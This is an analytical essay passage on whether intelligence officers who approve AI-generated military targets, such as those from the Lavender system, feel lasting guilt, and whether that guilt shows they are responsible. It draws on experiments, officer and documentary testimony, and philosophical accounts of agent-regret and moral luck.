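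When following orders, the volunteers said they felt less responsible. They also rated the shocks as less painful, although they knew the strength was the same. Brain areas that respond to other people's pain were less active, as was a pattern that earlier research had associated with guilt. That pattern is an indirect sign of guilt, but it fell along with the responsibility people reported. Orders seem to have reduced the volunteers' guilt during the act, rather than only giving them an excuse afterwards.

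Salatino and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, studied a task closer to an approver's work. Military cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They sometimes worked alone, sometimes with an AI that leaned towards attacking, and sometimes with one that leaned towards holding back. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases. The cadets also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI, including the cautious one.

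The researchers also measured the sense of agency, the feeling of causing what one's own actions bring about, indirectly, without asking people about it. This implicit sense of agency was higher when the choice was morally hard than when it was easy, whereas reported responsibility was lower when an AI was present than when it was absent. Because these are different comparisons, the two results need not contradict each other, and the rise in agency doesn't establish that approvers keep a hidden sense of responsibility beneath their denial. The safer conclusion is that people notice when a decision is serious and still hand over part of the responsibility for it.

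These studies are fairly consistent with the parcel-drone experiment, in which people with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash. Having an order, a machine's advice or no real alternative lowers felt responsibility within minutes. The cadets are a better stand-in for approvers than online volunteers are, but they also knew that nobody would die.

### Role, responsibility and knowledge

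The size of a person's role predicts distress poorly. Analysts did about as badly as drone operators, a technician with no say in any strike suffered for years, and the highest-ranking Canadians had the lowest scores. Role must matter somewhat, because someone with no part in a killing has little to feel guilty about, and the technicians in the 2011 survey were mostly doing well. But among people who had some part, a smaller role does not reliably mean less guilt.

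Felt responsibility has the best support as a predictor of moral injury. It predicted moral injury scores or PTSD symptoms in surveys of quite different groups, although the surveys cannot rule out that the injury came first. Knowledge of the outcome has weaker support on its own, since Linebaugh felt guilty without knowing of any error and Kimi was troubled by a decision that had turned out well. But knowledge did change how responsible Miller and Westmoreland felt. Miller believed he had been following a Taliban financier until the name reappeared, and then believed he had helped to kill a stranger. No study has measured role, felt responsibility and knowledge in the same people, so this ranking rests partly on a handful of individuals who chose to tell their stories.

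The experiments bear on how an approver feels at the time, and the testimony on how he may feel later. A man who signs off a machine's proposal under orders, with seconds to decide, will probably feel less responsible that day than someone who picked the target himself. But that feeling depends on what he believes about the list and his freedom to refuse, and he can revise both beliefs when he learns more. A published count of the dead, or a report on how the army set the threshold, could affect him as the second appearance of a name affected Miller, except that he would not know which of his approvals to regret.

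## What approvers of machine-generated targets have said

Only a few approvers have described their work in public, and almost all of them are Israeli. Six intelligence officers spoke to a journalist in 2024, a military psychologist has passed on what intelligence personnel told him, and 24 people, not all of whom approved targets, appear in a documentary. This is the only direct evidence so far, and none of it includes a clinical assessment, so it can show what some approvers felt but not whether any of them has a moral injury.

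### The six officers of 2024

Commentators most readily quote a remark by B., the senior officer who spent about 20 seconds on each junior target. He told +972 Magazine that he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He said that everyone there, including him, had lost people on 7 October, and added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

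An ethics commentary from the Prindle Institute (2024) attributes B.'s relief to alienation, arguing that people who are cut off from the causes and consequences of their actions end up with a duller conscience. That may be right, but B. was comparing the software with a grieving soldier, and he counted himself among the grieving. He may have meant that the software kept his own wish for revenge out of the choice of targets. If so, he found the killing easier because he thought it was fairer, and his relief would last only as long as he trusted the software. He did not sound numb about the campaign as a whole, since just before this he had called the amount of bombing "illogical" and said he could remember nothing like it.

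The same commentary quotes C., another officer, who said that "even if an attack is averted, you don't care" because 36,000 more targets were waiting. C. had just explained that the army sometimes could not bomb a house because too many civilians would die. So C. was indifferent to losing a target. The remark supports Kelman's idea of routinization, but it is poor evidence of what C. felt about the people killed.

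Other officers offered justifications. One defended the reliance on Lavender's lists by saying that a junior militant was not worth an intelligence officer's time. In war, he said, you accept the software's margin of error and the risk of killing civilians or attacking by mistake, and you are willing "to live with it". He was describing a policy, and it is unclear how much this has troubled him.

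Another source nicknamed the junior men "garbage targets". This officer was surprised that the army would bomb a house to kill a foot soldier, but thought these strikes more ethical than bombing high-rises "just for 'deterrence'". Judged by the number of deaths, this ranking is odd, because the army evacuated the high-rises first and bombed the junior men at home with their families. The officer seems to have cared more about whether a strike had a military purpose. A perceived lack of meaning also predicted distress in drone crews, so an approver's distress may not correspond closely to the number of civilians killed.

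The source who added some 1,200 names to the tracking systems on his own initiative came close to regret. It had made sense to him at the time, but "in retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he said, adding that people at high levels were not making such decisions. He had more discretion than B., who felt like a stamp. His near-regret fits the parcel-drone experiment, in which people with a real choice felt more responsible, better than the theory that lack of control causes moral injury. His comment about people at high levels could also be a complaint that the army had left so much to someone so junior. This is one man's remark, and he did not describe any lasting distress.

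Someone who had worked with the team that trained Lavender expressed the clearest unease, saying he was "bothered" that the training data treated civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. He knew how the list had been made, which approvers were not required to find out.

All six spoke within about six months of the 7 October attack, while the war was still going on. If guilt takes years to develop, it would not have shown up in interviews this early.

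### What a military psychologist heard

Yossi Levi-Belz, who heads a research centre on suicide and mental pain at the University of Haifa, gives a later and more clinical account. *The Heavy Mental Toll* (Rivlin, 2026) reports that Levi-Belz has served more than 300 days of reserve duty since October 2023 as a clinical psychologist in the Intelligence Corps. He has met hundreds of soldiers, first in the field and later in treatment rooms and at retreats.

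Some of the people Levi-Belz met in the Intelligence Corps told him that they had put X's on houses where strikes killed 2,000 to 3,000 Palestinians in the first month of the war, and that "it seemed right; it seemed justified". He said he did not mean this as criticism, because "that really is how we were and how we felt". He said the army's idea of acceptable collateral damage had been very rigid before the war and became much more fluid when it began.

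Levi-Belz's account is probably the closest thing to a clinician's report on approvers, but it is second-hand and leaves a lot out. He did not say whether software had proposed the houses. The Lavender officers also described marking houses, but some of the soldiers he discussed may have worked on targets that human analysts found.

It is also unclear whether the 2,000 to 3,000 deaths are one person's total or a team's. According to figures in the Lavender investigation, 6,120 people from 1,340 families died in the first month, more than half of all deaths. The full toll was therefore below about 12,250, and a single person who marked houses where 2,000 people died would account for roughly a sixth of it. The number is more likely a team's total or a loose estimate.

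The past tense in "it seemed justified" suggests that the speakers had since become less sure. Ynet's *Haunted by guilt and betrayal*, a shorter version of the same interview, begins the quotation with "At the time", which strengthens that suggestion. But Levi-Belz did not say that these particular people were in distress.

He stresses that moral injury can arrive late. It may begin a week or two after the event, when a reservist is out of uniform, or years later. He has met many people whose moral injury began when their first child was born. They held the baby, remembered something from the war, and could no longer reconcile what they had done or seen with their values.

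He did not say that any of these parents had worked in intelligence. Some may have served in earlier conflicts, since he gave the interview less than two and a half years into the war and has studied moral injury in Israeli soldiers since 2017 with his colleague Gadi Zerach, a psychologist at Ariel University. The pattern could still apply to approvers. Unlike a drone operator such as Tom, who remembers a particular child, an officer who approved a strike with an estimate of "ten civilians" has no such memory, and having a baby might lead him to picture those people for the first time.

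Levi-Belz also estimates that 40 to 50% of Israeli soldiers, and reservists especially, encountered potentially morally injurious events during the war. He said there were no confirmed data yet and based the range on clinical experience and preliminary samples. It covers the whole army, including infantrymen who shot people at close range as well as officers in targeting rooms. More importantly, it measures exposure to such events, not moral injury, though the headline over Rivlin's article presented it as one in two fighters being "at risk".

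Zerach said that in their 2019 research, 20 to 35% of Israeli soldiers reported at least one event during their service that could cause moral injury, a rate similar to that in other armies. Zerach also cited studies abroad suggesting that about 6% of people who report such events develop full moral injury. At that rate, if 40 to 50% of soldiers were exposed in this war, 2.4 to 3% would be morally injured. The foreign rate may well be too low for a war this intense. But even if the true rate were three times higher, under 10% of soldiers would be morally injured, and nobody knows whether the share among approvers would be higher or lower.

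Tamar Lavi, a trauma specialist who also appears in Rivlin's article, divides soldiers roughly into three groups. Some believe that what the other side had done to Israelis justified their own actions. Some accept that they did things in war that they would consider wrong in ordinary life, and can live with that, while others cannot. The people who marked houses sounded like the first group when they looked back on the early weeks. Levi-Belz's point about delay implies that soldiers can move between these groups, so one interview is not enough to assign an approver to a group permanently.

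The Israeli military avoids the phrase "moral injury" and speaks of "identity injury" instead, according to Rivlin. The subject is sensitive in Israel, and Levi-Belz recalled people standing up at lectures to shout that he and Zerach were calling soldiers immoral. He answers that moral injury occurs in every army that operates among civilians. The military's term is easier for such an audience to accept, but it removes the suggestion that the soldier may have something to regret. An officer who thinks he helped to kill a family might not recognise himself in a leaflet about identity. In October 2026, Levi-Belz warned in Zman Israel's *קללת הגיבורים* ("The Curse of the Heroes") that a society that expects soldiers to be heroes may leave them alone with moral wounds that raise the risk of suicide.

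### The speakers in *NAZA*

The largest collection of testimony is *NAZA*, the September 2026 documentary by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor. The directors interviewed 24 people on Tel Aviv rooftops at night, hiding the speakers' faces in darkness and altering their voices digitally. The speakers describe how they found targets and how the army decided before a strike how many civilians it was prepared to kill.

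The 24 speakers in the film may include some of the six officers in the 2024 Lavender investigation, so the two groups cannot be treated as separate samples. Abraham also wrote that investigation, and the directors say in +972 Magazine that they had already published some of the interviewees' testimony as news reports. Screen Daily (2026) quotes one speaker's view that AI should choose targets rather than "someone whose friend was killed by Hamas", which is so close to B.'s remark that the speaker could be B. It is also unclear how many of the 24 were approvers, since some supplied technical expertise.

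#### Guilt

According to the directors, some speakers said plainly that they had taken part in serious crimes and hoped their testimony would make the Israeli public face what the army had done. Others deliberated for months before agreeing to talk, and their motives included guilt, shame and pride. Abraham told Screen Daily that some were ashamed and felt that what they had done "shouldn't remain only in their heads". One speaker, asked why they had taken part in a genocide, answered "because we wanted to" and did not blame his orders or the software, according to The Film Verdict's *NAZA* (2026).

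Another man described in an impassive voice how he listened to the phone calls of two young sisters to find out when their father, a suspected Hamas operative, would be at home. The strike killed the girls and the rest of the family, and he then learned that the father had not been there. Unlike B., who knew only an error rate, this man knows which strike went wrong and whom it killed.

#### Justification

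Ynet's *‘That’s the building I need to strike’* (2026) describes the trailer, in which one speaker recalls a feeling after 7 October that "it doesn't matter what we do, they deserve it". Another told the directors that the prevailing view was that nobody in Gaza was innocent. Both were describing the mood around them, and neither remark shows that the speaker still agrees with it. *Document of an Atrocity* (Preziosi, 2026) reports more personal justifications. One interviewee said "We were cogs in a machine", and another shrugged and said that someone else would have done it if he had not.

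Osofsky and colleagues found much the same defences in American execution teams. "Cogs in a machine" is an old figure of speech and need not refer to the software. Nobody in the film seems to claim that he is innocent because Lavender is to blame for its mistakes. If approvers used the software mainly to shift guilt, that excuse would probably come up more often, although the interviewer may not have invited it.

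#### Detachment

One speaker said the work was "like a video game", a comparison that the American drone operators in Campo's study rejected. The two groups may have experienced the work differently, since those operators watched people die on camera while many Israeli intelligence staff worked from phone data and lists. Alternatively, the Americans may have wanted to sound professional to Campo, a fellow officer.

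Another speaker remembered the job as "insanely fun", and Preziosi thought he sounded suddenly surprised to hear himself say it. The officer who listened to hundreds of families before clearing the strikes on them had heard prayers, a crying baby and a man talking to his wife. Asked why he gave clearance, he replied, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." He knew far more about his victims than B. knew about his, but his answer was at least as cold. How listening to the families has affected him since is unknown.

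#### How many felt guilty?

Reviewers of the same 80-minute film disagree about how many of its 24 speakers are troubled by what they did. Screen Daily's critic thought that only a couple sounded as though they had few or no regrets, and that the others seemed unable to process what they had done. Daniels (2026), in a review titled *NAZA*, concluded that only a couple grapple with their actions. Preziosi heard a "cold, remorseless" account throughout, and The Film Verdict found some speakers oblivious and others soul-searching. On these readings, anywhere from two to 22 speakers could have a troubled conscience.

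The reviewers disagree on what the speakers said about orders. Daniels writes that many present themselves as simply following orders, while Preziosi writes that nobody uses that justification, although some come close.

This disagreement is partly due to the film. Its voices are digitally altered and its faces are in shadow, so a critic who hears remorse or coldness in a speaker's tone has very little to go on. Even if the film contained only interviews, each person would get an average of three minutes and 20 seconds. Screen Daily's review notes that Abraham asks about facts and only rarely about feelings. The directors say they chose not to dwell on their sources' moral feelings to keep attention on the victims. That is sensible for a film about who died in Gaza, but it makes *NAZA* a poor source on moral injury. A speaker who never mentions guilt on screen may have discussed it at length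 in footage the directors left out, or nobody may have asked him.

### Did the witnesses see enough?

The Israeli military rejects the film. Its chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, called it "an attack on the State of Israel" and promised to examine legal action against those involved, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* (2026). Hardly anyone in Israel had seen the film at that point. The security service, Shin Bet, asked whether the military had opened an investigation. The military replied that it had not, and had not decided whether it would, because its officials had not yet watched the film.

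The more substantial criticism expands on the military's complaint that the witnesses saw only the first stage of targeting. Zlochin (2026) argues in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* that intelligence officers locate targets and estimate how many civilians are present, while planners, operational commanders and air force staff decide whether to strike. He adds that the army deployed around 100 military lawyers within hours of the 7 October attacks. Israel National News' *NAZA’s allegation of a system* (2026) likewise calls the estimates "inputs into operational decisions, not the decisions themselves".

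Zlochin cites two reserve lieutenant colonels, Yair Miron and Sarit Zehavi. Miron wrote a rebuttal based on strike discussions he took part in during the war. Zehavi, who helped develop the assessment of civilian harm, says it was meant to reduce deaths, for example by changing the weapon, warning residents or cancelling the attack.

The Guardian, which produced the film, replied on 1 October that the participants included people involved in operations and in final authorisation. Zlochin answers that the newspaper's own coverage had repeatedly called them intelligence officers, and that the directors say only that "most" worked behind screens. The Guardian's reply and the directors' statement are compatible, since most participants could have been intelligence staff and a few final authorisers. But outsiders cannot check this, because the film conceals the participants' identities.

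The dispute matters less for moral injury than for the film's claim that the army killed civilians deliberately. An intelligence officer can report his own feelings accurately even if he did not attend the commander's meeting. He also counts as an approver despite his early place in the chain, because the army's own procedure requires an intelligence officer's approval before a strike, though that approval alone is not enough.

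The critics are right that if a commander could still cancel the strike, the officer who marked a house may never learn whether the army bombed it. He could feel guilty about a bombing that never took place, or feel nothing about one that killed a family. In such cases, testimony about guilt is good evidence of what the speaker feels but much weaker evidence of what happened.

In Ynet's *IDF: Hundreds of Gaza targets rejected to protect civilians and hostages*, a defence official says that every officer in the process has the authority to halt a strike or object to it. If approvers really had that power, their approval was more than nominal, and it would be harder for any of them to say that he was only a cog. But B. remembered superiors shouting for more targets, and a right to object is of little use under that kind of pressure. Participants in the parcel-drone experiment could also object,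 but those with only one available action rarely did.

### Who speaks, and at what risk

The directors say that they checked their allegations "multiple times with multiple individuals". This works for procedures and numbers, such as the limit on civilian deaths, but a second officer cannot confirm that the first is ashamed. The Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman, who has written a history of Israel's targeted killings, says in Zero Day's *The Israeli Intelligence Community’s Long History of Targeted Killings* that his sources were trained to manipulate people for a living, and that ego was a big part of why they talked. He responded by interviewing more people and collecting more documents, which does little to establish how someone feels.

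Anonymity probably makes speakers franker, because they have less to fear from the army and their neighbours. But unless the journalists keep in touch with them, anonymity also prevents researchers from finding them again in five or ten years, when Levi-Belz would expect some of the distress to appear.

The people who volunteered are unlikely to be typical. Someone in great distress may be unable to talk about it, and someone who regards the work as ordinary has little reason to meet a critical journalist. That leaves people with something to confess or boast about, and Abraham describes meeting both kinds. Officers who talk with the army's cooperation are selected differently. The Jerusalem Post (2026) interviewed four officers connected with a course that trains staff for "targeting cells". Its commander, who was never likely to talk about guilt in that position, said that the army avoids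 harming civilians because of its ethics and not for fear of foreign arrest warrants.

Legal risk probably distorts the testimony most. One man in the film says he would go to prison if the authorities learned who he was. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu responded to *NAZA* by announcing plans to raise defamation damages twentyfold and to revoke the citizenship of anyone who defames soldiers. The speakers could also, in principle, be prosecuted for what they did. PBS's *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the military announced its first criminal investigations into troop conduct in the Gaza war. These concern the killing of a five-year-old girl and her family and of 15 paramedics, not the approval of targets by intelligence staff. Still, a speaker who fears prosecution has a reason to sound more detached than he is. Saying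 "I feel guilty about that house" is close to confessing to a crime, and a defence lawyer might advise him to say "we were cogs" instead.

The directors regard the campaign as genocide, so a speaker who wants their respect, or the audience's, also has a reason to show remorse. Nobody can say how these opposing pressures balance out. The testimony shows that some people in these jobs felt ashamed and that others found the work easy, exciting or justified, but it can't be used to estimate what percentage reacted in each way.

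### Silence about Iran

There is no comparable testimony from the United States. No one who approved a target in the 2026 strikes on Iran is known to have spoken publicly about it, although one of those strikes was a catastrophe.

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials as saying that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gives a toll of at least 175 and describes the cause as a "targeting error". The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between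 2013 and 2016. An old record could therefore have listed the school as part of the base, but that would not explain why nobody caught the mistake.

None of this shows that software proposed the school as a target, but the strike has become part of the argument over AI in targeting. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not guarantee control over AI-enabled decisions. If the targeting staff relied on software, whoever approved the Minab strike would be the best-documented case of an approver whose mistake killed civilians. If they did not, the case would still be a useful comparison.

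The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, says that an independent investigation began in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike. In July the Pentagon had still not released the results, and Stewart and Ali (2026) describe the pressure on it to do so in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Even a full release might reveal little about whether the service members feel guilty, because people answering questions about a fatal error will probably stick to describing procedure.

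Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) cites officials involved in the investigation as saying that the US military knew within hours that it was responsible for the strike. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story, so the claim needs confirmation. If it is correct, an approver could have learned the same day what he had done. An approver of the Minab strike would have a specific building, date and list of children's names to think about, whereas the Israeli officers who adopted Lavender's list mostly had an error rate.

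## What lasting guilt shows about responsibility

Some of the speakers in *NAZA* were ashamed of what they had done, and after he left the US Air Force, Cian Westmoreland, the relay-station technician, came to feel partly responsible for deaths. The officer who signed feels guilty and software can't, but that difference doesn't show that the officer is the one responsible.

It is more tempting to treat lasting guilt as a sign of responsibility when a machine contributes to a wrongful killing, because it is otherwise hard to say who is to blame. Goetze (2022) describes this "responsibility gap" in *Mind the Gap*. The programmers, the politicians who bought the system and the officers who ordered its use can each say that they did not intend the death, and blaming the system achieves nothing, so a person who feels guilty for years seems to be the one responsible.

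In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Guilt presents the person who feels it as having done wrong.
2. Approvers of machine-generated targets feel lasting guilt.
3. Guilt that is strong and persistent is probably accurate.
4. So approvers have done wrong, and the responsibility stays with them.

The testimony is too thin to establish that approvers feel lasting guilt. Even if many do, the argument from guilt to responsibility works only if their guilt is accurate.

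### When guilt is fitting

Philosophers call an emotion fitting when it represents its object correctly. Zhao's *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* uses the example of fear, which represents something as dangerous, so fear of a rattlesnake in the wild is fitting but fear of a snake on television is not. On what Zhao calls the received account, guilt represents the person who feels it as having done something morally wrong, so it is fitting only if that person did. Whether the person deserves to suffer or would benefit from guilt is a separate question.

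People can feel an emotion they know is unfitting. Someone who grew up in an Orthodox Jewish home and later rejected its dietary rules may still feel guilty about ordering a Cuban sandwich, which contains pork and cheese. On the standard account, he still sees the sandwich as wrong at a gut level, though he no longer believes it is. An approver's guilt could likewise be a strong sense of having done wrong that he would reject on reflection. It could also be correct, and its strength doesn't show which.

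Zhao thinks guilt need not involve any sense of wrongdoing. When Darin Strauss was 18, a classmate on a bicycle swerved across two lanes in front of his car, and he hit and killed her. The police found he was not at fault, and he did not blame himself, but he felt guilty for decades because, he wrote, "I had killed someone." Elvis Presley told a friend he thought he had caused the death of his stillborn twin by taking more than his share of nutrients in the womb. Zhao concludes that guilt involves a sense that part of oneself is implicated in something bad.

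The argument from guilt to responsibility fails on either account. If the standard account is right, an approver who feels guilty sees himself as a wrongdoer but may be mistaken. If Zhao is right, he may not even see himself that way.

Survivor guilt is the clearest case of strong guilt without wrongdoing. People feel it when a disaster harms others but not them. MacKenzie and Zhao, in *Survivor Guilt*, point out that this guilt is never fitting on the standard account, because nobody is blameworthy merely for having fared better. They propose a different account, in which guilt is possible without self-blame. But even a philosopher who keeps the standard account has to accept that people can feel intensely guilty when they have done nothing wrong.

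Survivor guilt could also complicate the evidence from Israeli approvers. B. said that everyone he worked with had lost people on 7 October. An intelligence officer who lost a friend that day may feel guilty for being alive and for his service's failure to foresee the attack. A questionnaire about how guilty he has felt over the past month would not separate these feelings from guilt about the strikes he approved.

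How long guilt lasts is no better a guide to blame than how strong it is. Strauss felt guilty for decades about an accident he could not have avoided. In *Still Guilty*, the philosopher Randolph Clarke asks how long a wrongdoer remains blameworthy and whether forgiveness ends it, according to Florida State University's *FSU philosopher analyzes guilt, blame in latest research* (2022). The answer depends on what the person did and what has happened since, and has no necessary connection with how long he feels bad.

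### The lorry driver

An influential example of blameless distress is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who kills a child through no fault of his own. In the essay "Moral Luck", Williams says the driver will feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab. A spectator can wish the accident had not happened, but the driver also wishes he had acted otherwise, and he may want to make amends, even if only symbolically. Williams calls this agent-regret. He thinks it would be "a kind of insanity" never to feel it, although he accepts that people can take it to irrational and self-punishing extremes.

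Williams suggests a test for whether someone who pays for a harm he caused feels agent-regret or merely accepts that he should bear the cost. If he would stop feeling uneasy if an insurance company paid the victim instead, he regards the harm as an outsider would. The same test applies to an officer who approved a strike that hit a family's house by mistake. If he felt that the matter was closed once the army had compensated the family, he would not be feeling agent-regret, but he probably would be if he still wanted to do something for them himself.

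Agent-regret can also arise without regret about the outcome. In *The Purity of Agent-Regret*, Wojtowicz describes a rifleman in a firing squad who believes the convict deserved to die but regrets having killed him. An approver could likewise think a militant was a legitimate target and still wish somebody else had approved the strike. His regret would be sincere, but it would not show that the strike was wrong.

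Sussman (2014) notes in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* that other people treat the driver oddly. They readily tell him there is nothing to forgive, yet they would find something "profoundly amiss" in him if he worked this out and excused himself before anyone else did. *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck* describes the same reaction to Nick, who breaks some vases. People would tell him not to feel bad, but would think less of him if he felt fine about it.

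Sussman first considers explanations on which agent-regret is a mistake, but one a decent person would make. People tend to excuse themselves, so the driver is a poor judge of his own conduct. If he is unsure, it is better to apologise needlessly than to withhold an apology he owes. It would also be cruel to argue about his innocence with parents who have just lost a child. On these explanations, the driver's self-reproach shows that he is cautious and kind, but not whether he was careless.

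Sussman thinks agent-regret is rational in its own right. For a moment the driver was a threat to the child, and anyone could rightly have used force to stop the lorry, even though he had done nothing wrong. Bad luck had made him and the child's family enemies. When he asks for forgiveness and the parents tell him he doesn't need it, they jointly acknowledge that their enmity is over. If the parents never excuse him, Sussman thinks the driver may eventually excuse himself.

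The driver should therefore resist being excused at first, but not forever. An approver rarely has anyone who could respond to him as the parents could respond to the driver. The people he harmed may be dead. If relatives survived, they are probably on the other side of a war, and secrecy rules may stop him from contacting them or even describing what he did. His guilt could last for years simply because nobody has been able to respond to it, whether or not he was at fault.

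### Taking responsibility without being to blame

A person can owe something for a harm without being to blame for it. Alexander used the lorry driver example to argue that operators will feel responsible for what autonomous weapons do, but how they will feel is different from what they owe.

Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, compares two lorry drivers who have both neglected to have their brakes checked. A child runs in front of one of them and dies, while the other gets home safely. Wolf thinks they are equally to blame because they were equally careless. But if the first driver told himself that he was no worse than thousands of others and felt no more than the second, people would be appalled. He would be right about his share of blame, but he would be treating the child's death as having little to do with him. Wolf says he lacks an unnamed virtue, a willingness to take responsibility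 for the consequences of one's actions beyond what a fair observer would assign. Someone with this virtue offers to pay for a vase he broke even if it is unclear whether he was at fault.

Wolf had desk workers in mind as well as drivers. She writes that every day people in offices and laboratories "sign off on things to which they ought to put a stop", usually without any harm. Two officers might make identical 20-second checks on one name each, and the first name turns out to be a militant's and the second a stranger's. By Wolf's reasoning the officers are equally to blame, but the second has more to feel bad about. An investigator who judged them by the strength of their feelings would get the comparison wrong.

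David Enoch also separates being responsible from taking responsibility, in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011). A person is responsible for his own actions whether he likes it or not. He can't become responsible for Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves, however sincerely he announces it, because it is too remote from him. Other things, such as the conduct of his young children and the uncontrolled consequences of his own acts, fall in between. He is not responsible for these at first, but he can become responsible by taking responsibility, and he may have a duty to do so. Enoch therefore agrees with Williams that agent-regret is often appropriate, but thinks that this "shows nothing directly about responsibility".

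An approver is already responsible for signing. The death of a man whose phone had changed hands is closer to a consequence outside the approver's control, at least if the approver had no reason to suspect the phone had changed hands.

Goetze applies a similar idea, "moral entanglement", to weapons. People become entangled with the behaviour of someone or something else when it is unclear where their own agency ends. If a child pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, the child's parents should apologise and help clean up, although they did not pour it. Goetze imagines autonomous drones encountering and shooting the girl with the radio who walked around Paul Scharre's sniper team. It would be hard to show that the people who authorised the drones were to blame, but they would still owe her family a response, such as an apology, compensation or an explanation of what happened.

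An approver is at least as entangled as these people, since he consents to each target and not just to the use of a weapon. But on Goetze's account, entanglement is stronger when the role that connects a person to the harm is more central to his identity. A career intelligence officer would then owe more than a reservist who approved the same names and went back to his civilian job. That seems unfair to the career officer, and families in Gaza would have no reason to care about the difference.

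An approver can take on these duties without confessing to anything. In *Moral entanglement*, Goetze (2021) distinguishes accepting fault from assuming and fulfilling obligations. Some of the *NAZA* speakers hoped their testimony would make Israelis face what the army had done, and Goetze recommends giving this kind of account as one response. But the speakers' faces were hidden, so the families cannot tell which of them owes an explanation for which house.

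It is risky to ask junior officers to take responsibility for more than they are to blame for, because their superiors could welcome a conscientious approver who volunteers for the role that Elish calls a moral crumple zone. None of these three philosophers thinks that an approver's taking responsibility excuses anyone else.

### One hundred names

The lorry driver took care and could not have foreseen the child's death. The position of someone who approves machine-generated targets may be quite different. Suppose he reviews 100 names at 20 seconds each, which takes about 33 minutes. If 10% of the names are wrong, he knows to expect that he has approved about ten men who did not belong to the armed group, but he doesn't know which ten.

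If the errors are independent, the number of wrong names will usually fall between four and 16. The chance of none is 0.9 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about one in 38,000. Firing squads have often given one rifleman a blank without telling anyone who has it, and Wojtowicz notes that this lets each of them suppose he didn't kill anybody. An approver who signs a single name has a similar comfort, since he is probably right. By the seventh name, after less than two and a half minutes, he has more likely than not approved at least one wrong man, and by the hundredth he can't reasonably hope that he made no mistakes.

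The example is simplified. Checking that the voice is male would remove any women on the list, which might lower the error rate slightly. A commander may cancel some of the strikes, so ten wrong approvals may lead to fewer than ten wrongful killings. But the example also leaves out the families. If the army bombs men at home, relatives can die even when the name is correct, and an approver who sees an estimate of civilian deaths expects those deaths too.

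A lorry driver who knows that one journey in ten will kill a pedestrian should not be on the road at all, however carefully he drives. Neta Crawford, whose work Devitt discusses, distinguishes genuine accidents from "systemic" civilian deaths, which result from an armed force's own rules and procedures. The child's death in Williams's example is a genuine accident, but the ten wrong names are systemic because the army can predict roughly how many there will be before anyone looks at the list.

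Devitt also distinguishes recklessness, in which a person foresees harm and does nothing to prevent it, from negligence, in which he fails to consider it. An approver who knows the error rate and signs anyway has considered the possibility of harm, so if he is at fault, his fault is closer to recklessness.

He has two serious replies. The first is that he had no reason to reject any particular man, since each name was 90% likely to be correct and nothing he heard in 20 seconds gave him reason to doubt it. This is a good defence of each signature, but not of the decision to keep signing at that speed. If a fuller check took ten minutes per name and caught half of the errors, checking all 100 names would take 16 hours and 40 minutes and keep about five wrong men off the approved list. One officer could not give himself those hours, but he could ask for them, report the problem or decline the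 work. Any guilt he is right to feel is therefore mainly about accepting the procedure, not about failing to recognise a particular stranger.

His second reply is that war is more like driving an ambulance, because stopping would also lead to deaths. If the strikes were important enough to justify the expected mistakes, he did nothing wrong and only agent-regret would be fitting. This is the strongest defence, but it depends on facts about the campaign that an approver may be unable to judge. It works best for dangerous commanders and worst for junior militants. One Lavender source thought junior militants were not worth an intelligence officer's time, but it is hard to argue that a man is too unimportant to check yet important enough to justify bombing a home that has a one-in-ten chance of being the wrong man's.

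### Time, knowledge and freedom to refuse

Most philosophers think blame requires some control and some knowledge. In *Blameworthiness as Deserved Guilt*, Carlsson states the popular version of the control condition, that people are blameworthy only for what they control directly or indirectly. The table applies these conditions to different approvers, each of whom approved targeting a man who turned out not to belong to the armed group. It follows the received account, on which guilt is fitting only where there was fault.

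| Time for the check | What the approver knew | Freedom to refuse | What fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several hours | He studied the evidence, which gave no sign of the error | Yes | Agent-regret |
| Several hours | He knew the list contained errors but skipped the check | Yes | Guilt |
| 20 seconds | Superiors had assured him that the list was reliable, and he had no reason to doubt them | Yes | Agent-regret, and perhaps anger at his superiors |
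| 20 seconds | About one name in ten was wrong | Yes, at the cost of a reprimand | Guilt, unless the strikes were important enough to justify the risk |
| 20 seconds | About one name in ten was wrong | Only by going to prison | Agent-regret, and possibly some guilt |

An approver who knows that 20 seconds is too short to check a target, and who can refuse, is responsible for continuing. Lack of time excuses him mainly when it is combined with ignorance or coercion. He can therefore be to blame even when his approval is only nominal.

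Ignorance is harder to assess, because people can be to blame for what they don't know. Goetze summarises two views. Michael Zimmerman thinks people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if their ignorance results from something they knew was wrong when they did it. George Sher thinks they can be to blame without ever having realised they were acting wrongly, if their ignorance came from their own beliefs, desires and habits of mind. Zimmerman would probably excuse an officer who was busy and never thought to ask how accurate the list was, while Sher might not. Both could blame an officer who avoided asking because he suspected the answer.

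People also disagree about the prison case. Devitt holds that a coerced person cannot be morally accountable for the act, so only agent-regret would fit. A stricter moralist would say that going to prison is a lesser evil than helping to kill ten strangers, and that someone who chose to help should feel guilty, though less so than someone who faced only a reprimand for refusing.

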